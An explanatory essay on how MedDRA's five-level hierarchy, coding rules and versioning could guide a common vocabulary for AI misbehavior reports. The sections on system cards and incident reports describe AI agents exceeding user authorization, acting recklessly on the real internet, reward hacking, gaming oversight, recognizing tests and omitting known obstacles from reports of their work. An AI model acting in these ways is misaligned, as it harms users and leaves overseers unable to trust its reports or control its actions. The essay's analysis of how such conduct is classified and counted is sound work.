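# MedDRA's five-level hierarchy and versioning as a model for an evolving vocabulary of AI misbehavior

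## What MedDRA is, and the naming problem it shares with AI misbehavior reports

The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) is the vocabulary that drug companies and regulators use to record what went wrong for patients who took a medicine or received a vaccine. It belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), through which regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical rules. A separate Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) maintains the dictionary and releases a new version twice a year.

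AI developers now publish reports that, like drug safety reports, describe unwanted things a product did. AI misbehavior here means conduct by an AI system, in tests or in ordinary use, that its developer or user did not intend or authorize. Developers have no common vocabulary for it, so each picks its own terms, and these change from one report to the next.

### From a reporter's words to a count

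An adverse event report records that someone used a medical product and then had a health problem. In the United States, manufacturers must send these reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and consumers and health professionals can send them directly, according to *FAERS*, a National Library of Medicine catalogue entry. When the FDA opened a single new reporting platform in March 2026, it said that seven databases had been receiving about 6 million reports a year, covering drugs, vaccines, devices, cosmetics, tobacco and animal products.

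Specialists call the reporter's own words the verbatim. One patient might write "my heart was pounding", another "heart going like mad", and a nurse "palpitations". A computer that counts text strings will find three different events, with one report each. Coding prevents this. A trained person, or software that the person supervises, chooses the dictionary term that matches the verbatim, so all three reports end up under *Palpitations*. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration codes each report before it enters the public database so that related events appear together, as its *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* explains.

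Some verbatims are too ambiguous to code directly. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021), a set of training slides, gives the example "Glucose of 40". A blood glucose of 40 is dangerously low if the unit is milligrams per decilitre and dangerously high if it is millimoles per litre. A coder who guesses could record a false event, so the coder has to go back to the reporter or settle for a vaguer term. Every total of coded reports depends on many small judgments like this one.

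The people who use the totals are mostly looking for risks that nobody has noticed yet. A cluster of similar events under one drug can point to such a risk, and the FDA publishes the potential signals of serious risk that it identifies in its reports. Companies need the same coded data for clinical trial reports, regulatory submissions and product information. In Europe, companies and authorities exchange coded reports with each other and with the European safety database, EudraVigilance. Sender and receiver need to use the same version of MedDRA for this exchange to work. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) describes MedDRA as a code book for the exchange and asks the parties to coordinate the date on which they move to a new version.

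The counts have limits that no dictionary can remove. Nobody verifies most of the reports, and a report does not establish that the product caused the event. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that widely used products may collect more reports because more people take them, and that growth in the overall total probably reflects better reporting. A count can therefore rise because an event has become more frequent, because more people use the product, or because more people report. A dictionary can still keep a count from rising just because coders changed the terms they use.

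### The dictionaries before MedDRA

Until the late 1990s, organizations that handled safety data usually used at least two vocabularies, one for adverse reactions and another for diseases. MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) lists the usual pairs. European organizations combined the World Health Organization's Adverse Reaction Terminology (WHO-ART) with the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). American organizations used the FDA's Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms (COSTART) with a clinical modification of the same ICD revision. Japan had the Japanese Adverse Reaction Terminology (J-ART) and a companion medical vocabulary. Many organizations modified these vocabularies to fit their needs, and those with enough money wrote their own.

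According to the MSSO, the old vocabularies lacked precise terms for data entry, so coders often had to drop detail that the reporter had supplied. They also had too few levels between single terms and broad groups, and they dealt poorly with syndromes, in which several symptoms belong together. Some allowed retrieval along only one axis. If such a dictionary filed a viral infection of the liver under infections, someone searching for all liver disorders would miss it.

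*A case report*, a paper on grouping adverse reaction terms, explains why precision and grouping are hard to combine. Exact coding requires many narrow terms, but searching for drug risks requires similar conditions to show up together. When there are many narrow terms with few links between them, each term has only a handful of reports, and the analyst can miss a real signal.

Using several dictionaries also meant converting data between them. A company might code its clinical trials in ICD and, once the drug was on sale, code reports from patients in WHO-ART, COSTART or J-ART. To compare the drug's record before and after approval, someone had to convert one set of data into the other. Multinationals had the same problem whenever their subsidiaries reported to regulators with different requirements. Conversion took time, and it lost or distorted data because a term in one dictionary often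 had no exact equivalent in another.

ICH took up the problem in October 1994. Its expert group, with the European Union as rapporteur and a WHO observer, planned from the start to deliver both a terminology with agreed content and structure and an agreed framework for maintaining it. The group built on a dictionary from the British medicines regulator. ICH approved version 2.0 in July 1997, and the MSSO, which ICH had chosen by open tender, issued its first release, version 2.1, in March 1999. In *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) say MedDRA became an international standard because European, Japanese and American regulators adopted it. All three work for the MSSO, so their praise of the dictionary calls for some caution, but their account of its governance is straightforward. An ICH committee oversees the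 MSSO, regulators everywhere get the dictionary free, and companies pay according to their turnover.

Switching to MedDRA also made it harder to compare old and new data. The first release included the codes of matching terms from the older vocabularies to help organizations transfer their data. But the hierarchies above those terms were new, and the MedDRA MSSO warns that a data entry term from an older dictionary does not necessarily belong to the same broader concept in MedDRA. Totals in a WHO-ART table and a MedDRA table could therefore differ even if both covered the same patients.

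### System cards and incident reports

The nearest AI counterpart to a premarket safety report is the system card, a document in which a developer sets out a model's tests, capabilities and observed problems. OpenAI describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, when working as a coding agent, tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a different list: reward hacking (meeting a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose), the capability for sabotage, and evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognizes a test as a test).

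Incident reports more closely resemble the reports that arrive once a drug is on the market. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a plan for tracking, investigating and disclosing unwanted behavior in its models, along with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had acted on the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Its assessment names two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", Claude's tendency to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

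These descriptions are verbatims in the medical sense, except that the reporter is also the manufacturer. It is hard to tell which of them overlap. If an agent deletes a customer's files because they stand in the way of its task, both Anthropic's definition of recklessness and OpenAI's phrase about going beyond the user's intent apply. If the agent instead rewrites a second program that nobody asked it to touch, and does it well, OpenAI's phrase still applies but Anthropic's definition hardly does, since there is no harm. A combined count of the two companies' findings would therefore include some conduct that only one of them recognizes as a problem.

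Broad categories have the same weakness. Anthropic reported similar, low overall levels of "misaligned behavior" for Mythos 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8, counting both deception by the model and its cooperation with a user's misuse. Another developer could reasonably classify cooperation with misuse as a safeguard failure and leave it out of the total.

New names also appear from one card to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz says he concentrates on what is new in each card. His contents list singles out one section of the Mythos 5.2 card, on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites from which programmers download shared code. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, he quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's phrase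 doesn't specify whether this is dishonesty or poor reporting. That may be the right choice for a first observation, but readers can't tell from the phrase which earlier findings to group it with.

Reports that share a name for a behavior can still measure it differently. The change log of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra records that, after publication, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations, removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion, and added examples of cases flagged as "oversight gaming" and of others flagged only as "metagaming", two of its own labels. The examples help clarify the labels, but changing an evaluation can change the measured rate even if the label stays the same.

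Outside testers can partly avoid this problem by running the same tests on every developer's models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of reward hacking from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are comparable because one organization fixed the scenarios in advance. Incident reports are still needed for unexpected behavior that nobody has written a test for yet.

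### The question

Can one vocabulary add new behaviors as developers observe them while keeping counts under a given term comparable from year to year? No published proposal seems to apply MedDRA's design to AI behavior, so the terms and numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a vocabulary has the term *Action beyond authorization*. In the first year, coders file 100 reports under it, 30 of which concern agents that published software packages without permission, so the maintainers add the term *Unauthorized package publication*. In the second year, the agents behave as before and developers again send in 100 reports, but the coders file 70 under the old term and 30 under the new one. A reader who compares the two years will wrongly conclude that unauthorized action fell by 30% and that a new kind of misbehavior appeared.

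Refusing new terms keeps counts comparable from year to year, but it can hide changes within a category. If the maintainers had refused this one, the count would have been 100 in both years. Suppose that reports of package publication doubled from 30 to 60 in the second year while reports of all other unauthorized actions fell from 70 to 40. The count would still be 100, and readers would miss the rise in package publication, which is the change that matters most.

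The two demands conflict because a new term is useful only if it draws reports away from the terms coders used before, which changes what those older terms cover. Maintainers can have coders apply the new term to the first year's reports too, but this takes labor, changes totals that people have already published, and works only if the verbatims are detailed enough to identify the 30 reports. Maintainers can also keep every old term alongside the new ones so that old data stay readable. However, *How to interact with medical terminologies?*, a study of the specialists who search coded drug reports, observes that medical terminologies grow more complex as they evolve because they have to remain backward compatible.

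### A terminology and not a taxonomy

MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels, from terms close to the reporter's own words up to 27 broad classes. According to the MedDRA MSSO, the developers did not build it "as a formal classification or taxonomy", and a given level may be more specific in one class than in another.

MedDRA groups terms to help people find and present data. Experts put terms together because a physician or a safety analyst would want to see them together, and a concept can sit in two classes if two kinds of reader will look for it. In a strict taxonomy, by contrast, a stated principle divides the whole field, and each item has one place that follows from its definition. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* contrasts MedDRA, which it calls a "classic terminology", with SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary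 that defines its terms in a formal language. Software can reason over SNOMED CT's definitions to assemble new groups, while users of a classic terminology are limited to the groups that its experts made, mostly by hand.

The looser design is attractive for AI misbehavior. Published taxonomies of AI risks and incidents already exist, but a strict taxonomy of misbehavior would have to decide early what separates deception from error. That can depend on what happened inside a model, which investigators often do not know. MedDRA has terms for signs and symptoms as well as diagnoses, so a physician's report of a rash is usable even if the cause is reported later or never. A similar AI vocabulary could include a term such as the hypothetical *False report of task completion*, which coders could apply without judging motive. The drawback is that no definition determines where such a term belongs,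 so someone has to place it and others have to accept the placement.

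## Nausea: one report coded through five levels

MedDRA's maintainers decide where each term belongs in the hierarchy before any coder uses it. For each event, a coder chooses one term at the lowest level, which determines the event's classification at the four levels above.

Suppose a patient writes that she has felt queasy since she started a new medicine. The coder searches MedDRA for "queasy" and picks *Feeling queasy*. This is a Lowest Level Term (LLT), the most specific kind of term and the one coders assign to reports. It belongs to *Nausea*, a Preferred Term (PT), which stands for a single medical concept. Analysts usually count PTs, and Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, displays them in its public database. *Nausea* belongs to the High Level Term (HLT) *Nausea and vomiting symptoms*, which belongs to the High Level Group Term (HLGT) *Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms*.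 At the top is the System Organ Class (SOC) *Gastrointestinal disorders*.

Software looks up the four upper levels in tables that come with each release. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset for Assessing the Performance* (2026) used a language model to help convert the side effects listed in European product information into MedDRA terms. A program then read the levels above each PT from MedDRA's own files. The paper warns that some of its PTs are only near matches, which overall accuracy figures do not show. If a PT is wrong, the program will look up the wrong groups without warning.

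The MedDRA MSSO fixes the groups in advance so people entering data cannot make up their own. Two companies that both assign *Feeling queasy* will find it under the same HLT if they use the same version.

The table shows the example at each level and the number of terms in that level. *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination* lists the totals for version 24.0. Oracle's *Dictionary support*, which lists the dictionaries that one of the company's products accepts, includes version 29.0 from March 2026, which is newer than version 28.1.

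| Level | Term in this example | Version 24.0 (March 2021) | Version 28.1 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | *Gastrointestinal disorders* | 27 | 27 |
| HLGT | *Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms* | 337 | 337 |
| HLT | *Nausea and vomiting symptoms* | 1,737 | 1,739 |
| PT | *Nausea* | 24,820 | 27,163 |
| LLT | *Feeling queasy* | 83,291 | 90,471 |

In four and a half years the MSSO added a net total of two terms across the three upper levels, 2,343 terms at the PT level and 7,180 at the LLT level. The PT level, which is the one analysts count, gained about 500 terms a year and grew slightly faster in proportion than the LLT level.

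Each LLT belongs to exactly one PT. A PT can have any number of LLTs but always has at least one, because the MSSO automatically creates an LLT of the same name whenever it adds a PT. A PT may belong to several SOCs, but it can reach each of them by only one route. The MSSO intends HLTs and HLGTs for searching and presenting data, not for coding. If coders could file a report directly under *Nausea and vomiting symptoms*, nobody could later tell from the code whether the patient had vomited.

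### How an LLT relates to its PT

The MedDRA MSSO distinguishes five relations between an LLT and the PT above it.

| Relation | Meaning | LLT | PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A different term for the same concept | *Joint inflammation* | *Arthritis* |
| Lexical variant | Another form of the same expression, such as an abbreviation or a different word order | *AIDS* | *Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* |
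| Quasi-synonym | A term with a slightly different meaning that the dictionary treats as the same | *Bilateral otitis externa* | *Otitis externa* |
| Sub-concept | A more detailed case of the PT | *Bruising of face* | *Contusion* |
| Identical term | The PT itself, repeated at the lowest level | *Dementia Alzheimer's type* | *Dementia Alzheimer's type* |

Counting reports of joint inflammation as arthritis loses no information because the terms are synonyms, but grouping quasi-synonyms or sub-concepts under one term loses detail. For example, a count of *Otitis externa*, an inflammation of the outer ear, does not show how many patients had it in both ears, and a count of *Contusion* combines bruised faces with bruised legs. Analysts with access to the LLTs can recover this detail.

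The lowest level also accommodates non-medical differences between terms. PTs use British spelling, while the LLTs under *Diarrhoea* include both *Diarrhoea* and *Diarrhea*. Some LLTs are colloquial or specific to one culture, and the MSSO accepts that these may have no distinct translation in other languages.

At every level, MedDRA leaves out descriptions of severity unless they are essential to a concept. It also leaves out words such as "rare" and "frequent", which describe populations rather than a patient. If one patient feels slightly queasy and another is too queasy to work, the coder assigns the same LLT to both, and anyone who wants to tell the two cases apart needs information beyond the code.

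### Codes and retired terms

Every term has an eight-digit code. The first codes followed alphabetical order, starting at 10000001, and each new term gets the next free number. A PT and its identical LLT share one code. The digits don't show a term's level or organ class.

Because MedDRA's codes carry no meaning, the maintainers can move a term without renumbering it. If the first two digits stood for the organ class, a term moved to another class would need a new code, and every database that held the old one would need a correction. In MedDRA the code stays the same and only the link above it changes, but the same stored code can later count toward a different PT.

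The MSSO does not usually reuse a code for a new term, but it makes an exception for some renamed terms, such as when it corrects a misspelling. This is harmless as long as the concept stays the same. If a new name changed what the term covered, the same code would mean different things in older and newer data, and an analyst would also need the version to tell them apart.

MedDRA keeps terms that coders should no longer use and flags them as "non-current". One such LLT is *Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea*, which MedDRA inherited from an older vocabulary and which breaks the rule that a term should express a single concept. Since an LLT can belong to only one PT, the MSSO had to choose among the three symptoms, and it placed the term under *Vomiting* as the main or most clinically relevant effect. An old report with this LLT therefore still counts toward the total for *Vomiting* but not toward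 the total for *Nausea*.

A coder who receives the same complaint today should assign a separate term to each symptom, a practice called split-coding. Switching from the old compound term to split-coding could make nausea appear to increase. If ten patients a year report all three symptoms, the switch raises the yearly count of *Nausea* by ten, although patients feel no worse.

The flag also marks terms that are vague, outdated, cut short or misspelled. *HBV*, for example, can mean an infection with the hepatitis B virus or a test for it, so the MSSO made it non-current. Companies can use the flag to block such terms, but they have to set up their own software to do so. Oracle's *Use the MedDRA Browser* describes a search option that includes non-current LLTs, each marked with an asterisk. The National Library of Medicine gives non-current LLTs a separate label when it imports MedDRA into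 its collection of medical vocabularies.

### How consistently people code

The hierarchy can only group reports by the terms coders assign to them. *Quality of MedDRA® Coding in a Sample of COVID-19 Vaccine Medication Error* (Kralova, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,500 verbatims from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of safety reports. All described mistakes in using COVID-19 vaccines, such as a missed dose or an expired vial, and national authorities had already coded them. Two MedDRA experts independently compared each verbatim with its assigned term, then agreed on a final assessment with the other two authors.

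They could not judge 518 of the 1,500 verbatims. For 219 of these, the database held no free text about the mistake, and most of the others had only a brief description that the reporter would have had to clarify. Coders had handled 483 of the other 982 correctly and 499 incorrectly. The errors were 270 wrong PTs, 168 wrong LLTs and 61 cases in which the coder failed to split the verbatim into several terms, as it required, or split it badly.

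Many of the wrong PTs were too vague. One coder coded "Expired vaccine used" as *Vaccination error*, although MedDRA has an LLT with exactly those words. *Medication error* and *Vaccination error* make up 122 of the 270 wrong PTs. These mistakes matter for prevention because a clinic can do much more with a count of expired vaccines than with a count of unspecified errors.

A wrong LLT can be less serious. In one case, someone had injected a vaccine into the skin, and the coder chose the general *Incorrect route of product administration* instead of the more exact *Intramuscular formulation administered by other route*. Both LLTs belong to the same PT, so the PT count was still correct.

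Kralova and colleagues conclude that coders need more training, since the dictionary already had the specific terms. One of them is a consultant to the MSSO and contributes to its training courses, which is a reason to consider other explanations too. Some coders may choose a general term because the exact one is hard to find among tens of thousands of LLTs. The reviewers also had no access to the full case narratives. The error rate they found is not a good estimate for nausea, because coding a mistake often requires working out what went wrong, while patients usually report nausea directly.

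An older experiment on ordinary trial data found fewer problems. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched three databases for research on the reliability of coding. They included 12 of 520 studies, and only one had measured whether two people code the same events alike. In that study, by Toneatti and colleagues, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial. They chose different PTs for 32 events (12%). They differed on only about 5% at higher levels of the hierarchy, so many of their disagreements were between PTs in the same group.

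A medical committee also checked the codes, because two coders can agree and both be wrong. Schroll and colleagues report the share of inaccurate codes as 8% in their text, for cases that the coders had found easy, and as 13% in a table. When the study continued to 1,640 events, the share was around 10%. This is limited evidence for a vocabulary that so many safety decisions depend on, and it comes from an early version of MedDRA. Schroll and colleagues note that a larger dictionary could help coders, because more verbatims have an exact match, or could make them less consistent when a report is vague. They found no study that had tested this.

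Recent attempts to code reports by computer show that interpreting their wording still takes considerable judgment. *CTG-DB* (2026) describes a database built from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials. A program compared each distinct description of an adverse event in the registry with the names of MedDRA's PTs and LLTs. It matched 18.41% exactly and another 40.82% when it also accepted similar spellings. The remaining two fifths had no match. These figures count each description once, however often it was reported, so the share of actual events without a match may be quite different.

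### What the two lowest levels gain and lose

Because several LLTs can share one PT, reports can differ in wording and still be counted together. Schroll and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports "headache" before taking a trial drug and "head pain" after it. Comparing the words would make the head pain look like a new adverse event, but an analyst who compares PTs will probably recognize the same complaint and not attribute it to the drug. The grouping also helps with searches. The FDA recommends an option in its drug label search tool that adds every LLT under the same PT to a query, so a user who enters one expression also finds the others.

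MedDRA can also capture more of what reporters write than some of its predecessors could. In a 1997 comparison that Schroll and colleagues summarize, researchers coded the same trial in MedDRA and in COSTART, the FDA's older vocabulary. MedDRA had exact or acceptable matches for 90% of the descriptions, and COSTART had them for 62%. The researchers used 267 different MedDRA terms and 169 COSTART terms, and the list of the ten most common adverse events differed substantially between the two vocabularies.

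Extra precision also spreads the same events over more terms, which can hide a signal. Schroll and colleagues cite an estimate that insomnia could fall under any of 11 PTs. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) presents guidance for product labels that says drug companies should manually combine terms for the same phenomenon, such as sedation, somnolence and drowsiness, to avoid diluting the true effect. *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination* found the PTs in American vaccine reports so fragmented that it converted them all to HLTs before looking for differences.

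So a PT can be too broad for one purpose and too narrow for another. Someone who wants to know whether a drug bruises the face needs LLTs, while someone looking for any effect on sleep may need several PTs together. The upper levels don't always help with the second problem, because the MSSO chose the groups in advance and a drug may cause symptoms that belong to several of them.

The design also cannot stop people from choosing a misleading term. Schroll and colleagues recall a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, whose investigators first described the drug as generally well tolerated. More patients on paroxetine than on the comparison treatments had "emotional lability". The FDA and independent experts later found that the coders had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. The coders had put other such cases under aggression or worsening depression.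 Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was deliberate. Readers of the published tables could not have noticed it, since they never saw the verbatims. An AI developer that codes reports about its own models could miscode them in the same way without readers noticing, unless it also published the original descriptions or let outsiders check the codes.

Coding a report according to the rules can still obscure important information. The coding manual that Schroll and colleagues reviewed told coders to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration, and to record a suicide attempt only if the report clearly stated that purpose. This keeps coders from guessing at motives, but Schroll and colleagues object that it makes suicide attempts harder to find. The hypothetical AI term *False report of task completion* would involve the same trade-off, since its total would count deception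 and error together.

The two levels are most useful to an AI vocabulary because they let maintainers add a new name without creating a new count. In the earlier invented example, the new term *Unauthorized package publication* drew 30 reports away from *Action beyond authorization*, which looked like a decline. If the maintainers had instead made the new term an LLT under the PT *Action beyond authorization*, all 100 reports in the second year would have counted toward the PT, and the false decline would have disappeared. Coders would still have filed 70 reports under the old LLT and 30 under the new one. The PT count would also have stayed the same if some coders hadn't heard of the new LLT and had kept using the old one.

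The PT count would still not show the change if package publication doubled to 60 reports while other unauthorized actions fell by 30. A reader of the LLT counts would see 60 reports of package publication in the second year and none in the first, because the LLT did not exist then. Someone would have to recode the first year's verbatims to learn that the number had doubled. The maintainers could instead wait for a third year of reports, which would show whether the behavior was still spreading but not when it had begun.

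## Congenital teratoma: one term in several organ classes

A teratoma is a tumor that can contain several kinds of tissue, including hair and teeth, and some babies are born with one. The PT *Congenital teratoma* belongs to two SOCs, *Congenital, familial and genetic disorders* and *Neoplasms benign, malignant and unspecified (incl cysts and polyps)*, an arrangement called multiaxiality. An analyst who suspects that a drug harms unborn children will therefore find such a case among birth defects, and a colleague who suspects that the drug causes tumors will find it among tumors.

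Terms can fit several classes because the 27 classes are defined by different principles. Many are defined by a part of the body, such as *Gastrointestinal disorders*. *Infections and infestations* is defined by cause, and *Surgical and medical procedures* by purpose. The MedDRA MSSO treats two more as exceptions to this scheme. *Social circumstances* describes the patient rather than the event, and *Product issues*, which the MSSO added in version 19.0, covers product faults.

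MedDRA can classify a viral infection of the liver by both its cause and its site. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* shows that *Hepatitis B* falls under *Hepatobiliary disorders* through the HLT *Hepatic viral infections*. Because it is an infection, it also belongs to *Infections and infestations*.

A PT can belong to any number of SOCs, but because it has only one route to each, it can't appear in two HLTs of the same SOC. This matters most for inherited disorders, which often affect several organs. The MSSO divides the congenital class mainly by organ and files each disorder there under its most clinically significant effect. A syndrome that damages both the heart and the eyes would appear under only one of those organs in the congenital class, but it could still have separate links to *Cardiac disorders* and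 *Eye disorders*.

The MSSO can also link a whole group at once. The HLGT *Diabetic complications* belongs to both *Metabolism and nutrition disorders* and *Endocrine disorders*, and every HLT inside it appears in both. But the MSSO doesn't add every link that would make medical sense. Most PTs in *General disorders and administration site conditions* have few links to other classes, because full linking would create too many. The group for immunodeficiency disorders likewise includes only well-defined secondary immunodeficiencies, because adding every possible one would make it too large to analyze.

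### Choosing the primary class

Safety reports often contain a table that covers each class in turn. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also uses the classes as headings for side effects in a medicine's product information. EMA's *Appendix II to the QRD templates for human medicinal products* (2026) refers companies to the MSSO's guide for the names and order of the headings. The order is not alphabetical because that order would differ between languages.

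If *Congenital teratoma* appeared under both of its classes in a table of all classes, each report of it would count twice. To prevent this, the MSSO gives every PT one primary SOC and makes any others secondary. Such tables list the PT only under its primary SOC.

A PT with only one SOC has that SOC as its primary. For other diseases and symptoms, the general rule is to choose the class for the part of the body where the condition mainly shows itself. The rule has three exceptions:

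- Congenital and hereditary anomalies go to *Congenital, familial and genetic disorders*.
- Neoplasms, which are abnormal growths of tissue, go to the neoplasm class, except for cysts and polyps.
- Infections go to *Infections and infestations*.

If a PT falls under more than one exception, the congenital class has priority over neoplasms, and neoplasms have priority over infections. *Congenital teratoma* therefore has the congenital class as its primary SOC and the neoplasm class as its secondary one.

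The developers made these exceptions to help analysts detect signals. Under the general rule, a malformed heart would count under *Cardiac disorders* and a malformed kidney under *Renal and urinary disorders*. A drug that caused different defects in different children might then add only one or two cases to each of several classes, where nobody would notice them. With the exception for congenital disorders, all the defects appear together in the routine tables.

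Polyps follow the general rule, so *Aural polyp*, a growth in the ear, has *Ear and labyrinth disorders* as its primary SOC and the neoplasm class as a secondary one. A table of primary SOCs therefore counts cysts and polyps outside the neoplasm class, even though that class has "incl cysts and polyps" in its name.

Other placements depend on what usually causes a condition. Bone fractures have *Injury, poisoning and procedural complications* as their primary SOC because most result from trauma, while osteoporotic fractures belong primarily to *Musculoskeletal and connective tissue disorders*. After advice from an expert panel, the MSSO put *Liver injury* under *Hepatobiliary disorders* and *Traumatic liver injury* under injuries. The primary class reflects the typical case, which may differ from the reported one. If a drug has weakened a patient's bones and the reporter writes only "broken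 wrist", the event counts as an injury.

### Three ways to count the same reports

Suppose a drug has 20 reports, each with one PT. Of these, 3 have *Congenital teratoma*, 5 have *Aural polyp* and 12 have *Blood glucose increased*, a test result that belongs only to *Investigations*. The placements in the table are MedDRA's, but the numbers are made up.

| SOC | *Congenital teratoma* | *Aural polyp* | *Blood glucose increased* | Count of every placement | Count under primary SOCs only |
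|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Congenital, familial and genetic disorders* | 3 (primary) | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| *Ear and labyrinth disorders* | – | 5 (primary) | – | 5 | 5 |
| *Neoplasms benign, malignant and unspecified* | 3 (secondary) | 5 (secondary) | – | 8 | 0 |
| *Investigations* | – | – | 12 (primary) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | | | 28 | 20 |

Counting every placement gives a total of 28 for 20 reports. It also distorts the proportions, lowering the share of test results from 60% to 43%.

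Counting only primary SOCs gives the correct total but leaves the neoplasm class empty. Someone who saw only this table could conclude that nobody had reported a growth of any kind. An analyst who searches the neoplasm class alone, including its secondary terms, will find 8 reports. The MSSO allows this because reports are counted twice only when someone adds the classes together. Anyone who publishes a count for a single class should therefore state whether it includes secondary terms.

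The primary SOC prevents one PT from being counted twice, but the totals still count events rather than patients. If a baby had both a teratoma and high blood glucose, the coder would assign two PTs, and the baby would appear in two classes.

An AI vocabulary could list a hypothetical term such as *Unauthorized package publication* under both unauthorized actions and security breaches in the same way, as long as its maintainers chose one of the two categories to count it under in totals.

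### Classes with no links to others

A PT in *Investigations*, *Social circumstances*, or *Surgical and medical procedures* appears in no other class.

The MSSO attributes this to what the classes contain. *Investigations* covers tests and their results, not medical conditions. *Social circumstances* covers background about the person, so it includes *Drug abuser*, while *Drug abuse* is under *Psychiatric disorders*. A procedure may appear in a report because it treated the adverse event, is part of the patient's history, or relates to the condition for which the patient took the drug. The MSSO therefore regards the procedures class as more of a "support" class for recording cases and building searches.

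There is also a good medical reason to avoid links for test results. High blood glucose can be a sign of diabetes, but it has other causes, so filing the result with diabetes would suggest a diagnosis that no doctor had made.

The drawback is that searches miss relevant reports. *Diabetes mellitus* belongs to both *Metabolism and nutrition disorders* and *Endocrine disorders*. An analyst who searched only those two classes for signs of diabetes would miss all 12 reports of high blood glucose in the table. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* gives the example of a search for heart attacks. *Troponin T increased*, a blood test result that can indicate damage to the heart muscle, has no link to *Myocardial infarction*, so software cannot use the hierarchy to connect them.

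Sometimes the reporter's wording decides the class. *Proteinuria* is under *Renal and urinary disorders* and *Protein urine present* is under *Investigations*, although both mean there is protein in the urine. The MSSO generally treats terms with "high" or "low" as test results, but it makes exceptions for common usage. For example, the LLT *Blood pressure high* belongs to the PT *Hypertension*, under *Vascular disorders*. An analyst has to look up such placements because the general rule would give the wrong class.

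To help with these searches, the MSSO publishes Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs), which are lists of PTs related to a particular condition or topic. An SMQ can include PTs from any organ class. For example, the SMQ for opportunistic infections combines terms for infections with terms for relevant test results.

### Uneven groups without formal definitions

The groups inside each class are also based on mixed principles. The MSSO divides *Cardiac disorders* partly by anatomy and partly by disease process, and *Nervous system disorders* by anatomy, cause and disease process. *Gastrointestinal disorders* has separate HLGTs for infections and inflammations, which other classes often combine. Infections of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, are grouped with other pleural disorders, not with respiratory tract infections. Some groups collect terms that didn't fit elsewhere. For example,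 the HLT *Bladder disorders NEC* ("not elsewhere classified") contains a narrowing of the bladder, an inflammatory lump and a widening of small blood vessels.

Groups at the same level also differ in breadth. CIOMS (2018) examined whether HLTs could serve as entries in reference safety information, the list of reactions that a company already recognizes for its product. The HLT *Renal lithiasis* had only three PTs, all for kidney stones or calcium deposits in the kidney, and CIOMS considered it potentially suitable without changes. Most HLTs were too broad to describe a single medical concept. CIOMS's later *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024) presents a separate method for grouping reactions on labels.

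A group can be too broad and too narrow for the same search. According to *How to interact with medical terminologies?*, the HLGT *Coronary artery disorders* contains *Myocardial infarction* and *Coronary artery embolism*, which are relevant to a search for heart attacks. It also contains *Chest discomfort*, which is not specific enough, and lacks the troponin result. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* similarly concludes that a single HLT or higher group is seldom reliable for finding all the terms on a safety topic. An HLT groups only terms from the same SOC, so it cannot bring together the effects of anaphylactic shock (a severe allergic reaction) on the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs.

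Reorganizing the hierarchy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A presentation on EMA's website describes a new HLGT that combined medication errors with other problems in using a product. A search on this broader group would find problems that often accompany errors, but it would also return irrelevant cases for anyone who wanted only true errors. It would still miss errors that had led to reports of product faults or accidental exposures. The presentation concludes that the hierarchy alone is "not sufficient to retrieve potential cases" and describes an alternative that uses labels, which it compares to hashtags, to mark relevant terms wherever they are in MedDRA.

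A more fundamental criticism is that MedDRA's groups have no formal definitions, unlike the concepts in SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT's hierarchies can have more than ten levels, according to *Using SNOMED CT in combination with MedDRA* (2009), and the July 2008 version had 315,550 active concepts. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* attributes MedDRA's limitations to its emphasis on classification, which makes it harder to analyze reports at different levels of detail. But it also notes that MedDRA predates the current emphasis on formal definitions, and that SNOMED CT is too large for people to use directly in full. MedDRA's smaller size is an advantage for coding adverse events.

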